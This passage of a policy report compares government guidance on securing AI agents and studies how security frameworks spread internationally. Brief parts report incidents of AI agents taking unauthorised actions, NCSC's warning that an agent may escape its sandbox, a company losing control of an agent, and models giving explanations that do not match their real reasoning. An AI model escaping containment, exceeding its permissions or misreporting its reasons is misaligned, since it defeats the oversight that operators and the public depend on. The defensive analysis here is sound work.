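Britain's NCSC softened the message from the beginning. In its own summary of the joint guidance in May, it wrote that agents were likely to bring significant benefits, "particularly" (rather than only) where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low-risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's advice to start small and plan for failure.

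On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, NCSC published interim advice in a blog post. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), NCSC advises organisations to first work out how much autonomy a system needs, then model the threats to its prompts, tools and networks, and choose controls to match. NCSC also gives advice for higher-risk deployments, which organisations should avoid according to the introduction to the joint guidance.

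NCSC's main measure for higher-risk agents is the sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach. It wants organisations to run these agents in sandboxes routinely, block network connections by default and allow only those the task requires. It also warns that an agent may find a weakness in the sandbox and escape, so organisations should keep the agent separate from the systems that support it. The joint guidance recommends sandboxes too, but mostly for testing agents and for the early stages of deployment.

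Suppose a logistics company wants an agent to rebook delayed shipments. Following NCSC's advice, the company would run the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to its carriers' booking systems. The agent would have its own identity and credentials that expire soon after each task. A named employee would be responsible for the agent, monitor it and be able to stop it at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the underlying AI model. The joint guidance already recommends separate identities, short-lived credentials and ways to interrupt an agent. NCSC adds detail on how to contain an agent and shut it down.

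NCSC says that formal guidance will replace its interim blog post, and CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency is working on this with partners. If those partners are the other Five Eyes agencies, the blog post may be an early draft of the next joint text. If they are British companies and departments, the UK will have its own guidance in addition to the guidance from others that it has already signed.

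The *Cyber roundup* from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, passed the August advice on to members and recommended updating staff training to cover agents. The roundup only mentions the advice, but it reaches people who run finance departments and may never visit NCSC's website.

#### The United States

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices on incidents with rogue agents. CISA and the NSA had signed the joint guidance, but NIST had not. The joint guidance has a short passage on "rogue agents", mainly about agents that attackers have compromised, and its advice on incident response amounts to making a plan, testing it and being ready to contain the damage. The American practices therefore add to a subject the joint guidance covers thinly.

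They also show that signing joint guidance does little to restrict an agency. When CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance in May, it told organisations to read and implement it. Five months later it signed a second list without the Australian, British, Canadian or New Zealand agencies. The two lists need not conflict, but an American company now has to read both to know what its government recommends, while a New Zealand company has only the first from its own government.

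### NIST's work on standards

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, three months before the joint guidance. Crowell & Moring noted in May that the guidance and standards were still under development.

The joint guidance recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic identity, so that other systems can tell which agent they are dealing with. Two software companies could both follow this advice and still build products that cannot read each other's agent identities. A technical standard would specify what an identity contains and how to check it, so that a bank's system could verify an agent that a customer had bought elsewhere.

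Companies are likely to have more influence over standards for agents than they had over the joint guidance. They build the products that follow a standard, and technology companies have already published protocols for agents. NIST also often works with industry, as it did on its cybersecurity framework. Companies that already sell agents have an interest in standards that match their existing products. Such standards can be adopted faster, but they can also leave out protections that no large supplier has built yet.

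The joint guidance already relies on earlier NIST work, citing the AI Risk Management Framework, the framework for secure software development and the guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request instead of trusting whatever is inside its network. The agencies recommend managing the risks of agents within an organisation's existing cybersecurity framework, which for many organisations is NIST's. They also cite the British AI code and the European standard based on it. A company can therefore follow the joint guidance without choosing between the American and European approaches.

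Each new NIST standard for agents will also make the low-risk limit a little harder to justify, because the agencies tie their caution to immature standards.

### From advice to requirements

The joint guidance has seen little enforcement so far, but Crowell & Moring expects it to influence US government purchasing and gives two examples. The Department of Defense plans compulsory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress has told it to base them on existing reference documents to the "maximum extent feasible". A proposed clause for contracts with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, would require AI suppliers to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data.

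Neither example is regulatory referencing yet, because the law firm predicts influence and does not claim that either text names the joint guidance. The guidance would also be hard to write into a contract because its practices have no thresholds, so a buyer would have to add them. For example, the agencies recommend keeping comprehensive logs in a storage-efficient way but give no minimum retention period. A supplier that deleted its logs after 30 days could still claim to follow the joint guidance but would break the proposed clause.

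The guidance could have some legal use without any of this. Crowell & Moring advises companies to check their agents against the risk lists the agencies recommend, because doing so may create a defensible record that they considered the risks. Unlike Ohio's legal defence, such a record is not guaranteed to carry weight in court.

All the signatories belong to the Five Eyes, so 13 of the 18 countries that signed the 2023 guidelines are missing. Copyright is little obstacle to other governments, since anyone may translate or adapt the Australian edition if they credit it. Canada has published a French version, but its federal agencies publish in both official languages anyway, so this is not evidence of interest abroad. Singapore, which signed in 2023, revised its own framework for agents less than three weeks after the joint guidance came out and did not cite it, possibly because there was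 no time.

Australia may be the first signatory to legislate on part of what the guidance covers, although an incident prompted this, not the guidance. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), followed the OpenAI incident that affected Services Australia, which pays welfare and health benefits. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Under the recommendations, officials would consider requiring organisations to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a set time, but the review itself doesn't create that requirement.

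The incident also exposed a gap in the joint guidance. The agencies mostly advise organisations on the agents they build, sell or run themselves, but Services Australia had to deal with somebody else's agent. Taking care with its own agents would not have protected it, though the ordinary security measures in the guidance's appendix might have helped. Reporting rules would address a different part of the problem, which is how soon the government learns that a company has lost control of an agent.

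## Guidance on AI agents in the EU, China, Japan and South Korea

China issued a national policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026, a week after the Five Eyes agencies published their joint guidance. Japan had added agents to its voluntary AI guidelines in March. The EU and South Korea have general AI laws that cover agents without treating them as a separate category. The data protection authorities of Spain and France have published non-binding texts on agents.

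| Place | Main official text that reaches agents | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with a Commission answer on how it treats agents | Adopted 2024 | Binding law, with a non-binding explanation |
| Spain | Data protection authority's guidance on agentic AI | 18 February 2026 | Advice on binding law |
| France | Data protection authority's joint note on agentic AI | 20 July 2026 | Exploratory advice on binding law |
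| China | Implementation Opinions on AI agents, from three agencies | 8 May 2026 | Government policy document |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | Voluntary guidelines |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Binding law |

### How EU law reaches agents

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that affect its surroundings. Agents fit this definition easily. The European Commission answers a question about agents on its help pages for the Act. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's advisory council on AI and digital policy (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL), treats it as settled that the Act applies to agents. The Commission's answer is only an explanation, since the EU's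 Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

The Act's duties depend mostly on what a system is for. A shop whose agent answers customers' questions has to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and has few other duties. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Its provider must ensure that people can oversee it, that it logs events automatically and that it is protected against attacks. The employer must keep the logs for at least six months and assign someone competent to oversee the agent. CIANum and CNIL expect the Act to apply in full in 2027.

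This approach is awkward for an agent with no fixed purpose. Suppose a company sells a general office agent without mentioning recruitment, and a manager asks it to read 200 applications and pick ten people to interview. Under the Act, an organisation that puts a general system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties, so the manager's employer might have to document and test a product it didn't build. The manager may not realise that a single request had this effect. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, whose work CIANum and CNIL cite, have suggested adding agents to the Act explicitly.

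The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies when an agent handles personal data. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, were drafting guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply together, due by the end of 2026. The Board had already published an opinion on AI models and guidelines on collecting data from websites. In July 2026 CIANum and CNIL were still urging the Board to write recommendations for developers and users of agents, which suggests it had none.

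ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mainly advises, and its guidance does not bind companies. CIANum and CNIL draw on documents from the Commission, the Board and the Council of Europe, but none from ENISA. This is only weak evidence about ENISA's work, because they were writing about personal data, not security in general.

### Advice from the Spanish and French authorities

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, was first to issue guidance on AI agents. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the 81-page document as aimed at companies that process personal data while designing or using agents. Much of it concerns who is responsible under the GDPR, where a controller decides why and how to use personal data and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A clinic that rents an appointment agent from a software company would normally be the controller, and the software company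 its processor. But if the agent passes a patient's details to an outside calendar service, the clinic has to work out what role that service plays.

The AEPD expects the controller to design and document these data flows, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* describes the guidance as a framework for managing agents, not a ruling on any particular case.

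CNIL and CIANum's note, published five months later, explains how agents put six GDPR principles under strain. For example, the GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. An agent with access to an employee's mailbox, calendar and documents may read all of them to answer one question, then store what it found or send it to an outside service. The GDPR also gives people the right to have their data erased. If someone deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent, several agents may still have copies in memory, and the person may not know which agents have them or whom to ask.

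CIANum and CNIL's discussion of human approval matters most for companies. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. CIANum and CNIL read a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA to mean that human involvement counts only if it has a real influence on the outcome. A bank employee who approves every loan refusal an agent proposes without reading the file would probably not meet that standard. IMDA only suggests that companies look out for such automation bias, but in France the bank could be breaking the law.

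CIANum and CNIL suggest several technical safeguards:

- Each agent could have its own memory, closed to other agents, with entries that expire automatically.
- The agent could run in a sandbox that gives it only the data and services it needs.
- The organisation could rank actions by risk, and require a person's approval for the most serious ones.
- The user could have a switch that stops the agent at any time.
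- For each task, the user should be able to see which data, agents and outside services were involved, and in what order.

The note doesn't specify how soon entries should expire or which actions always need approval. It states that the problem is unsolved and that fast-moving technology will test its proposals. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* likewise describes the note as exploratory and points out that the note announces no further guidance. TrustArc (2026), a privacy software company, lists a CNIL article on the same subject, dated 5 August and also non-binding.

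Still, a French company has more reason to read this note than a Singaporean company has to read IMDA's framework, because CNIL enforces the GDPR and can impose large fines. It can't fine anyone for ignoring the note, but its inspectors may well ask the questions the note raises.

### China's policy, standards and binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents* with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the official definition covers systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Japan's definition leaves out memory, which the French document describes as a main source of risk.

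The Opinions have economic aims as much as protective ones. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the three agencies want to support "AI Plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy, and to foster the orderly growth of agents as products and services. The industry ministry, MIIT, and other ministries had already promoted agents in factories in their *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

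In China, "opinions" are policy documents that set goals for ministries and local governments. They usually affect companies through the rules those bodies write, the standards they commission or the projects they fund. They are therefore not quite voluntary frameworks like NIST's or IMDA's, which an organisation can apply to itself.

Binding rules and national standards are more detailed. Some Chinese standards are mandatory and others recommended, but a recommended standard can still matter a great deal if regulators use it to judge compliance. For example, CAC and other agencies issued binding measures that require labels on AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard specifies how companies must apply them. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. China can thus use a standard to specify how to meet a general duty, whereas Italy put the details in a binding act of its cybersecurity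 agency.

A Chinese company that offers the public an agent able to write messages and make images must therefore already comply with several binding rules, including those on generative AI, content labels and personal information. These rules apply to the agent's output and data whether or not anyone calls it an agent, but they cover less of what it does, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* argues that the Opinions changed this in May by treating agents as a subject of governance in their own right, whereas earlier regulation concentrated on registering models, moderating content and handling data.

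More binding rules may follow. According to PolicyCN, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan. PolicyCN also reports that about two weeks before the Opinions came out, the authorities blocked a foreign purchase of the Chinese agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The government evidently considers agents a strategic industry, so it is unlikely to see rules about them as purely technical.

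### Japan adds agents to its guidelines

Japan's communications ministry (MIC) and economy ministry (METI) jointly publish the country's main AI guidelines. They merged three older documents into the first version in April 2024 and have revised it every March since. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) describes the guidelines as non-binding "soft law". The ministries chose this form partly because they feared that detailed legal obligations would hold back innovation. The guidelines carry no penalties, but the ministries warn that companies may lose business if society considers their efforts inadequate. Japan also has an AI law, fully in force since September 2025, which mainly promotes research and use.

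Version 1.2 is the first to define agents, according to JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese foundation that works on digital policy. It defines an agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". The ministries add that this includes systems with only a certain degree of autonomy, so a simple assistant that books meetings could qualify.

In slides from 12 March 2026, MIC and METI set out the new advice for three kinds of business: developers, who build AI models; providers, who turn them into services; and business users. The new examples of AI services include an agent that suggests and books trips. The right-hand column below applies the advice to such an agent.

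| Business | What the ministries added | A hypothetical booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Limit the data the system handles, and check that a model is authentic | The developer confirms that nobody has tampered with the model it builds on |
| Provider | Restrict connected tools and permissions, and build in human judgement | The agent can search all flights but needs approval to pay for one |
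| Business user | Check the agent's operation history regularly, and have people decide where serious harm is possible | A travel agency reviews last week's bookings and handles medical requests itself |

The ministries also warn developers against trusting an agent's account of its own reasons. When a language model explains a decision, it produces a plausible justification that may not describe how it reached the decision. An auditor who asks the booking agent why it chose a flight could get a sensible answer that has little to do with the real cause. This warning is more specific than a general call for transparency, and it affects what a company can accept as evidence.

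According to METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of an expert meeting on 5 March, members asked for concrete measures such as sandboxing because the security section called only for reasonable measures given the technology of the time. They also wanted checks that a model is authentic, and basic principles for dividing responsibility between agents and people. The slides from a week later included the authenticity check. But the security principle in the final main text still calls only for "reasonable measures" and does not mention sandboxes. The ministries put most of their practical advice in a separate appendix, so companies that read only the main text will learn little about how to secure an agent.

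Version 1.2 barely covers groups of agents working together. The ministries call this "agentic AI", mention it in a footnote, and say in the slides that it could amplify risks. They plan to define it and describe its risks in later revisions, drawing on outside literature. IMDA took only four months to add a section on the subject to its framework.

### South Korea's general law

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to AI systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it covers agents without needing a separate definition. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI. High-impact uses include hiring and loan screening. A bank that let an agent assess loan applications would have to manage the risks, make sure people could oversee the agent and keep records of what it had done. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first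 year.

Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, more than a year before Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes guidance, so neither can have influenced its original text. Korean ministries and the privacy regulator can add voluntary guidelines, which may deal with agents more directly. The Act alone is therefore no evidence that South Korea has ignored foreign advice. South Korea's intelligence service signed the 2023 joint guidelines on AI security, and the country recognises Singapore's labels for smart devices, so its officials already have ways to receive such advice.

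### Who borrowed from whom

Japan gives the clearest evidence of borrowing, because its ministries name their sources. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists the main documents they used as references. Four are American or British: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its cybersecurity framework, the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, and the UK-led joint guidelines of 2023. The others include the EU's AI Act and texts from the G7, the OECD and UNESCO. The appendix also contains a crosswalk to the listed documents. A footnote in the main text refers readers to the joint guidelines for details of security methods, which makes Japan one of the few signatories that visibly use them.

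The references are better evidence of where the guidelines' general principles came from than of where their advice on agents did. All of them predate version 1.2's coverage of agents, and the listed edition of NIST's cybersecurity framework is the outdated version 1.1.

Singapore's framework is not on the list of main references. A JIPDEC report mentions it, along with NIST's initiative on standards for agents, but calls it an early document that still lacks a record of implementation and evaluation. JIPDEC is not a ministry, so the mention is not evidence of government uptake. The dates also make it less likely that Singapore's framework prompted Japan's guidance on agents. MIC discussed agents in a paper from 2 December 2025, seven weeks before the framework's launch at Davos, giving products such as OpenAI's Operator as examples and noting that about 70% of companies were adopting agents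 or considering it. Singapore's text could still have influenced details in the last two months of drafting. The Five Eyes guidance came out a month after version 1.2, too late to influence it.

Companies supplied some of the text in Japan's guidance. The appendix describes how ten companies and the city of Kobe manage AI, and version 1.2 added two contributions, from IBM and Amazon Web Services. Both concern the companies' general AI policies, so they are not evidence that either company shaped the advice on agents.

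The French note relies mainly on EU law and CNIL's earlier advice. It also cites a Council of Europe draft on language models, and the agent protocols of Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of widely used technology. It doesn't cite the Spanish guidance, IMDA's framework or the Five Eyes text, although all three were available. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, lists the British, Spanish and Singaporean authorities' work on agents beside the French note, but the comparison is the law firm's own. The blog also reports that CNIL connects the note to its exchanges with foreign counterparts, including the G7 data protection authorities. Ideas may have spread through those exchanges without being cited. The overlap in advice, such as sandboxes and human approval, doesn't show whether they did, because security specialists recommended both long before 2026.

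Some similarities have an older common source. The AI Act, the Japanese guidelines and the Korean Act all describe AI systems in terms of differing levels of autonomy, as does the OECD, whose definition the Japanese ministries reproduce. The ministries also print the definition of an agent from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 beside their own. In the standard, an agent pursues "its own goals", whereas the Japanese definition refers only to a specific goal, without stating whose it is.

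China's official explanations trace the Opinions to the State Council's AI Plus policy. This link establishes their domestic authority, but Chinese policy documents seldom cite foreign ones, so the lack of a foreign citation is weak evidence of what the drafters read.

Japan's next revision will be a better test of whether foreign advice on agents spreads. It is due around March 2027 if the ministries keep to their usual timing. They have already said they will consult outside literature on groups of agents, and by then they will have both Singapore's section on the subject and the Five Eyes guidance. They usually list their references, so readers should be able to tell whether they used either.

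## What made frameworks spread

NIST's framework and Britain's Cyber Essentials have had 12 years to spread to other countries, while Belgium's CyberFundamentals and the joint AI security guidelines have had about three. The table shows how far each security framework spread and how many months that took after its first publication. It includes Cyber Essentials and Australia's Essential Eight, which have barely spread abroad.

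| Framework | Lead country and first text | Company role | Furthest spread abroad | Months to first foreign adaptation | Months to first international standard | Months to first binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | United States, February 2014 | Hundreds took part in the drafting; business groups translated and promoted it | Basis of binding rules in Italy | 24 (Italy) | None that reproduces it | 39 (US agencies), 86 (Italy) |
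| CyberFundamentals | Belgium, 2023 | No known drafting role; outside experts reviewed the 2025 version | Joint ownership with Romania and Ireland | 14–25 (Romania) | None | 10–21 (Belgium) |
| Cyber Essentials | UK, June 2014 | Private certifiers carry out the checks | No official uptake | None | None | 6 at most (UK suppliers) |
| Essential Eight | Australia, 2017 | None known | Mention by a US agency | None | None | 55–66 (Australian agencies) |
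| Smart device code | UK, October 2018 | Advised on the code; helped write the European standard | Mutual recognition of labels; binding rules in Australia | 3–14 (Finland) | 4 (specification), 20 (full standard) | 66 (UK), 89 (Australia) |
| AI security guidelines | UK with the US, November 2023 | 11 named contributors | Joint signature by 18 countries | None confirmed | 17 (specification), 25 (full standard) | None |

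Each lag is the number of months between two dates. NIST published its framework in February 2014 and Italy's adaptation came out in February 2016, so the lag is 24 months. The British device code dates from October 2018 and the law from April 2024, so the lag is 66 months. The lag is a range when one of the dates is given only as a year. CyberFundamentals appeared in 2023 and Romania joined in February 2025, so the lag is 14 to 25 months.

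Some entries in the table depend on judgement. Romania became a co-owner instead of writing its own version. Finland worked from a draft of the European device standard, not from the British code, and the table treats European standards as international. The table leaves out Singapore's rule for Wi-Fi routers because it covers only one product. Including Singapore's 2024 guidelines on securing AI would give the last row a lag of 11 months, but their similar structure doesn't prove borrowing.

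The three frameworks that gained a foreign adopter did so within about two years, while Cyber Essentials has gone more than 12 years without one. Another country could still adopt it, because policies can spread very slowly. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) cites research by Tews, Busch and Jörgens, who found that laws protecting soil, air and water took four to five decades to spread across the OECD and central and eastern Europe. But security checklists go out of date faster than environmental laws, and Australia is already retiring the Essential Eight.

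### Company co-authorship

Companies that answer to several regulators have good reason to want a single framework. ONCD's *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024) summarizes what companies and others told the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director about overlapping rules. Many complained that regulators did not accept one another's evidence, and that complying with several regimes for the same risk left less money for security. A council of financial firms reported that many security chiefs in its sector spend from 30% to more than 50% of their time on compliance. Respondents wanted regulators to keep aligning with NIST's framework. They may have overstated the burden because they wanted less paperwork, but their preference for one framework seems credible.

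Companies can also spread standards between countries. The best statistical evidence concerns ISO 9000, an older standard for quality management. *Global competition, institutions, and the diffusion of organizational practices* (Guler, Guillén and MacPherson, 2002) studied certificates in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998 and found that governments and foreign multinationals were the main sources of pressure on firms to get certified. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* uses a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, and its results suggest that part of the spread ran from customers to their suppliers abroad. Exporters may therefore adopt management practices from the countries they sell to.

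However, these companies were buyers, and the evidence that it helps to have companies as authors is much weaker. Italy adapted NIST's framework before American business groups did most of their promotion. CyberFundamentals had no known corporate author and still gained two foreign co-owners. The 2023 AI guidelines credit OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, among others, yet few of the signatories have visibly used them. So company co-authorship is neither necessary nor sufficient for a framework to spread. It could still help a little, but a small effect would be hard to detect because most failed frameworks have left no trace to study. Karch and colleagues saw the influence of professional associations on interstate compacts only after they added the failures to their sample.

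Companies can also change what spreads. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Influence alone isn't capture under this definition, since companies also supply expertise that governments lack. The researchers held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas the traditional concern is that large firms lobby for strict rules to shut out rivals. But most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

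In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. They chose articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three AI summits, when companies were lobbying hard, so the count doesn't show how common these tactics are at other times. Companies also have less reason to fight a text that doesn't bind them.

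*A Bias Towards Business?*, a 2006 study by Jason and Susan Yackee cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), tested this more systematically for ordinary American regulation. It found that federal agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups.

The British AI code is a milder example of this. DSIT softened one requirement as techUK had proposed but made other provisions stricter. Vague wording, such as "regularly" instead of a six-month interval, helps a text spread but also weakens it, and companies are not always the cause of the vagueness.

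Company co-authorship therefore helped only modestly to spread frameworks. Companies matter more as customers who require their suppliers to follow a framework, which they can do without having helped write it. They probably influence a framework's content more than comparisons of drafts show, because the agenda is set before the first draft.

### Regulatory referencing

Researchers adapted NIST's framework for Italy 62 months before the prime minister's decree of April 2021 made parts of it binding, so the decree can't have brought the framework to the country. It did make the framework more demanding. Companies using the voluntary version chose which outcomes mattered, but more than 20,000 organisations now have to meet specific requirements under NIST's codes.

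Demand for Belgium's CyberFundamentals framework came from NIS2, which bound the Belgian, Romanian and Irish governments. Belgium's NIS2 rules gave the framework legal weight in October 2024, and Romania joined four months later. That sequence looks more favourable to the idea that law spreads frameworks, but the Belgian decree had no authority in Romania or Ireland, and Ireland joined without giving the certificate any statutory force.

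Australia's record is mixed on whether making a framework compulsory helps it spread. It made all eight strategies of the Essential Eight compulsory for its own departments in July 2022, and no foreign government followed. But it borrowed its smart-device rules from Britain. In 2024, the year the British rules took effect, Australia passed an act that made binding the same three of 13 guidelines that Britain had, so in this case a law did help at least part of a framework spread to another country.

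The difference is probably who has to comply. The Essential Eight rule binds officials in Canberra, and a ministry elsewhere gains nothing by copying it. A product rule also binds foreign manufacturers who want to sell in the country. Once they have changed their products' passwords and published a contact address for Britain, meeting the same demands from a second government costs them little extra, so they have little reason to object.

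EU data protection law is the best-known example of this kind of spread. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two ways EU rules spread. Companies apply them outside the EU because a single product or policy is cheaper, and foreign governments write similar rules into their own law. The General Data Protection Regulation had a strong effect on companies and had already influenced the law of more than five countries. The report tentatively attributes much of the effect on companies to unusual features of data protection, such as the law's broad application to organisations outside the EU. Most security frameworks don't apply to foreign organisations in this way.

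Laws can also help end a framework, as EU product rules helped end Finland's label for smart devices. When several regulators each make their own framework binding, companies face the duplication that respondents described to ONCD.

NIST's framework spread for years through translations, adaptations and guidance, with little help from foreign laws. It is the best counter-example to any strong claim that laws make frameworks spread. It also fits a wider preference among governments for non-binding arrangements. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) observe in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* that states have not embraced formal multilateral cooperation on cyber operations, while non-binding agreements on responsible behaviour have multiplied.

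It helps to treat a framework's start and its later growth as separate questions, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2011) did for an international management standard. Law does little to introduce a framework to other countries. It mostly entrenches a framework that is already there, and does so more thoroughly than anything else, because organisations that ignored the voluntary version now have to read it. Law does, however, spread a framework to other countries when several face the same legal deadline or when the rule binds foreign sellers. Of the three factors, regulatory referencing has the clearest effect, but more on how deeply a framework takes hold in each country than on how many countries it reaches.

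### Small states as norm entrepreneurs

Belgium, Finland and Singapore did a lot to spread security frameworks, which fits an older idea about small countries. Ingebritsen (2002), in *Norm Entrepreneurs*, argued that the Scandinavian countries, militarily weak and economically dependent, deliberately promote new norms on the environment, conflict resolution and aid. Persuasion makes sense for countries that lack the power to coerce others. *Fantasy, Distinction, Shame* is more sceptical and treats the image of the Nordic "good state" as a brand. A country with a good brand can also have good policies, but its reputation for promoting norms is not evidence that other countries adopted them.

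Estonia is the usual example in cybersecurity. *Small States and Big Ideas* (Crandall and Allan, 2015) found that NATO membership had helped Estonia promote cyber norms, but that the alliance also had limits as a vehicle for them. *Let Them Roar* (Adamson and Homburger, 2019) reaches a similarly positive view of Estonia and the Netherlands, but covers only norms "by states for states", which say how governments should behave towards one another in cyberspace. Success with such norms is weak evidence about technical rules, because a rule against attacking another country's power grid in peacetime can spread through speeches and votes, while a rule on backups needs someone to write a test for it.

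Singapore's regional diplomacy is a closer parallel to the frameworks. *Singapore as A Norm Entrepreneur in Strengthening Regional Cybersecurity* (Anshari, 2026) traces Singapore's work on a shared ASEAN computer emergency response team for exchanging information about cyber threats. Singapore proposed the mechanism, ASEAN's digital ministers adopted it in 2021, and the members agreed on an operational framework in 2023. In 2024 they accepted Singapore's offer to fund and host the team for ten years, at an estimated cost of $10.1 million. Anshari calls Singapore a norm entrepreneur, but the norms came largely from the United Nations, and Singapore adapted them to the region and funded the regional team. Unequal resources among the members have made the mechanism hard to put into practice.

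Countries divided the work on frameworks in the same way. The United States, the UK and Australia produced the original lists of measures. Belgium turned NIST's outcomes into a certificate, and Finland and Singapore built labels on the device standard. These last three countries spread norms that others had written, and added ways for one government to check and accept what a company had done in another country.

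RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that small states are increasingly accepted as "honest brokers" on AI, citing the playbook for small states that Singapore launched with Rwanda. The argument is reasonable, although a Singaporean institution is not a neutral judge of it. But Singapore also recognises a device label from Germany, which is not a small state.

Most small states did nothing notable with these frameworks, and the exceptions had capable agencies and money. Size seems to matter less than whether a government has a competent agency and some reason to want foreign partners. Singapore's framework for AI agents is a better test of whether a small state can originate a norm, because it did not start from another government's text on agents. No foreign government has visibly adapted it yet.

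### What eight frameworks can establish

There are eight cases, five on security and three on guidance for AI agents, and the three on agents are too new to show whether they will spread. Three factors that are each either present or absent can combine in eight ways, so eight frameworks could at best supply one example of each combination, leaving none to check whether a result was luck. The cases are also not independent, because CyberFundamentals grew out of NIST's framework and the British AI code grew out of the joint guidelines.

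A few cases can still refute a general rule. One framework that spread without corporate authors shows that corporate authors are not necessary, and one binding rule that nobody copied shows that a domestic law is not enough. A few cases can also establish the order of events, as in Italy. But they can't show how much each factor contributed, or how often a framework with all three would fail to spread.

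Similar texts are also weak evidence of borrowing. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) gives two explanations for the similarity besides shared problems: widely circulating norms and a limited vocabulary for describing AI.

Studies with many countries can separate some of these explanations. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, recorded when countries adopted their first national cybersecurity strategy. A strategy is a government's plan for itself rather than a list of practices for companies, but no treaty obliges a country to write one. Of the 160 countries in the study, 97 adopted one between 1999 and 2018.

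For each year, the researchers compared the countries that adopted a strategy with those that had not yet adopted one, and they expressed the result as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, and 1.26 means a 26% higher yearly rate of adoption. The table shows the results of the model that includes all their explanations together.

| Characteristic of a country | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
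|---|---|---|
| Internet users as a share of population | 1.95 | 1.36–2.80 |
| Democracy | 1.94 | 1.20–3.12 |
| Allies that already have a strategy | 1.26 | 1.06–1.51 |
| Membership of international organisations | 1.24 | 1.02–1.50 |
| Large cyberattacks it has suffered | 1.07 | 0.97–1.18 |
| Countries with the same language that have a strategy | 0.99 | 0.88–1.11 |
| Countries with similar colonial experience that have a strategy | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

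The ratio in every row except democracy, which is a yes-or-no category, describes an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ. Kostyuk and Sidorova conclude that countries follow their allies and the organisations they belong to, and that attacks don't drive adoption. The intervals support an association with allies, but allies tend to have similar institutions and the same suppliers, so some may have reached the same decision separately. Internet use has a larger ratio than either alliances or organisations, although the researchers treat it only as a background variable. This larger ratio suggests that governments act when they have more to protect, whatever their allies do.

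The finding on attacks also covers only part of their possible effect. The model measures attacks on the country itself and controls for changes that affect all countries at once, so it could miss the effect of an attack on one country that alarmed many others. The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia may have had this effect. *Strategically Normative* (2023), which examines 106 national strategies, describes those attacks as a turning point and notes that governments adopted most of the strategies after them.

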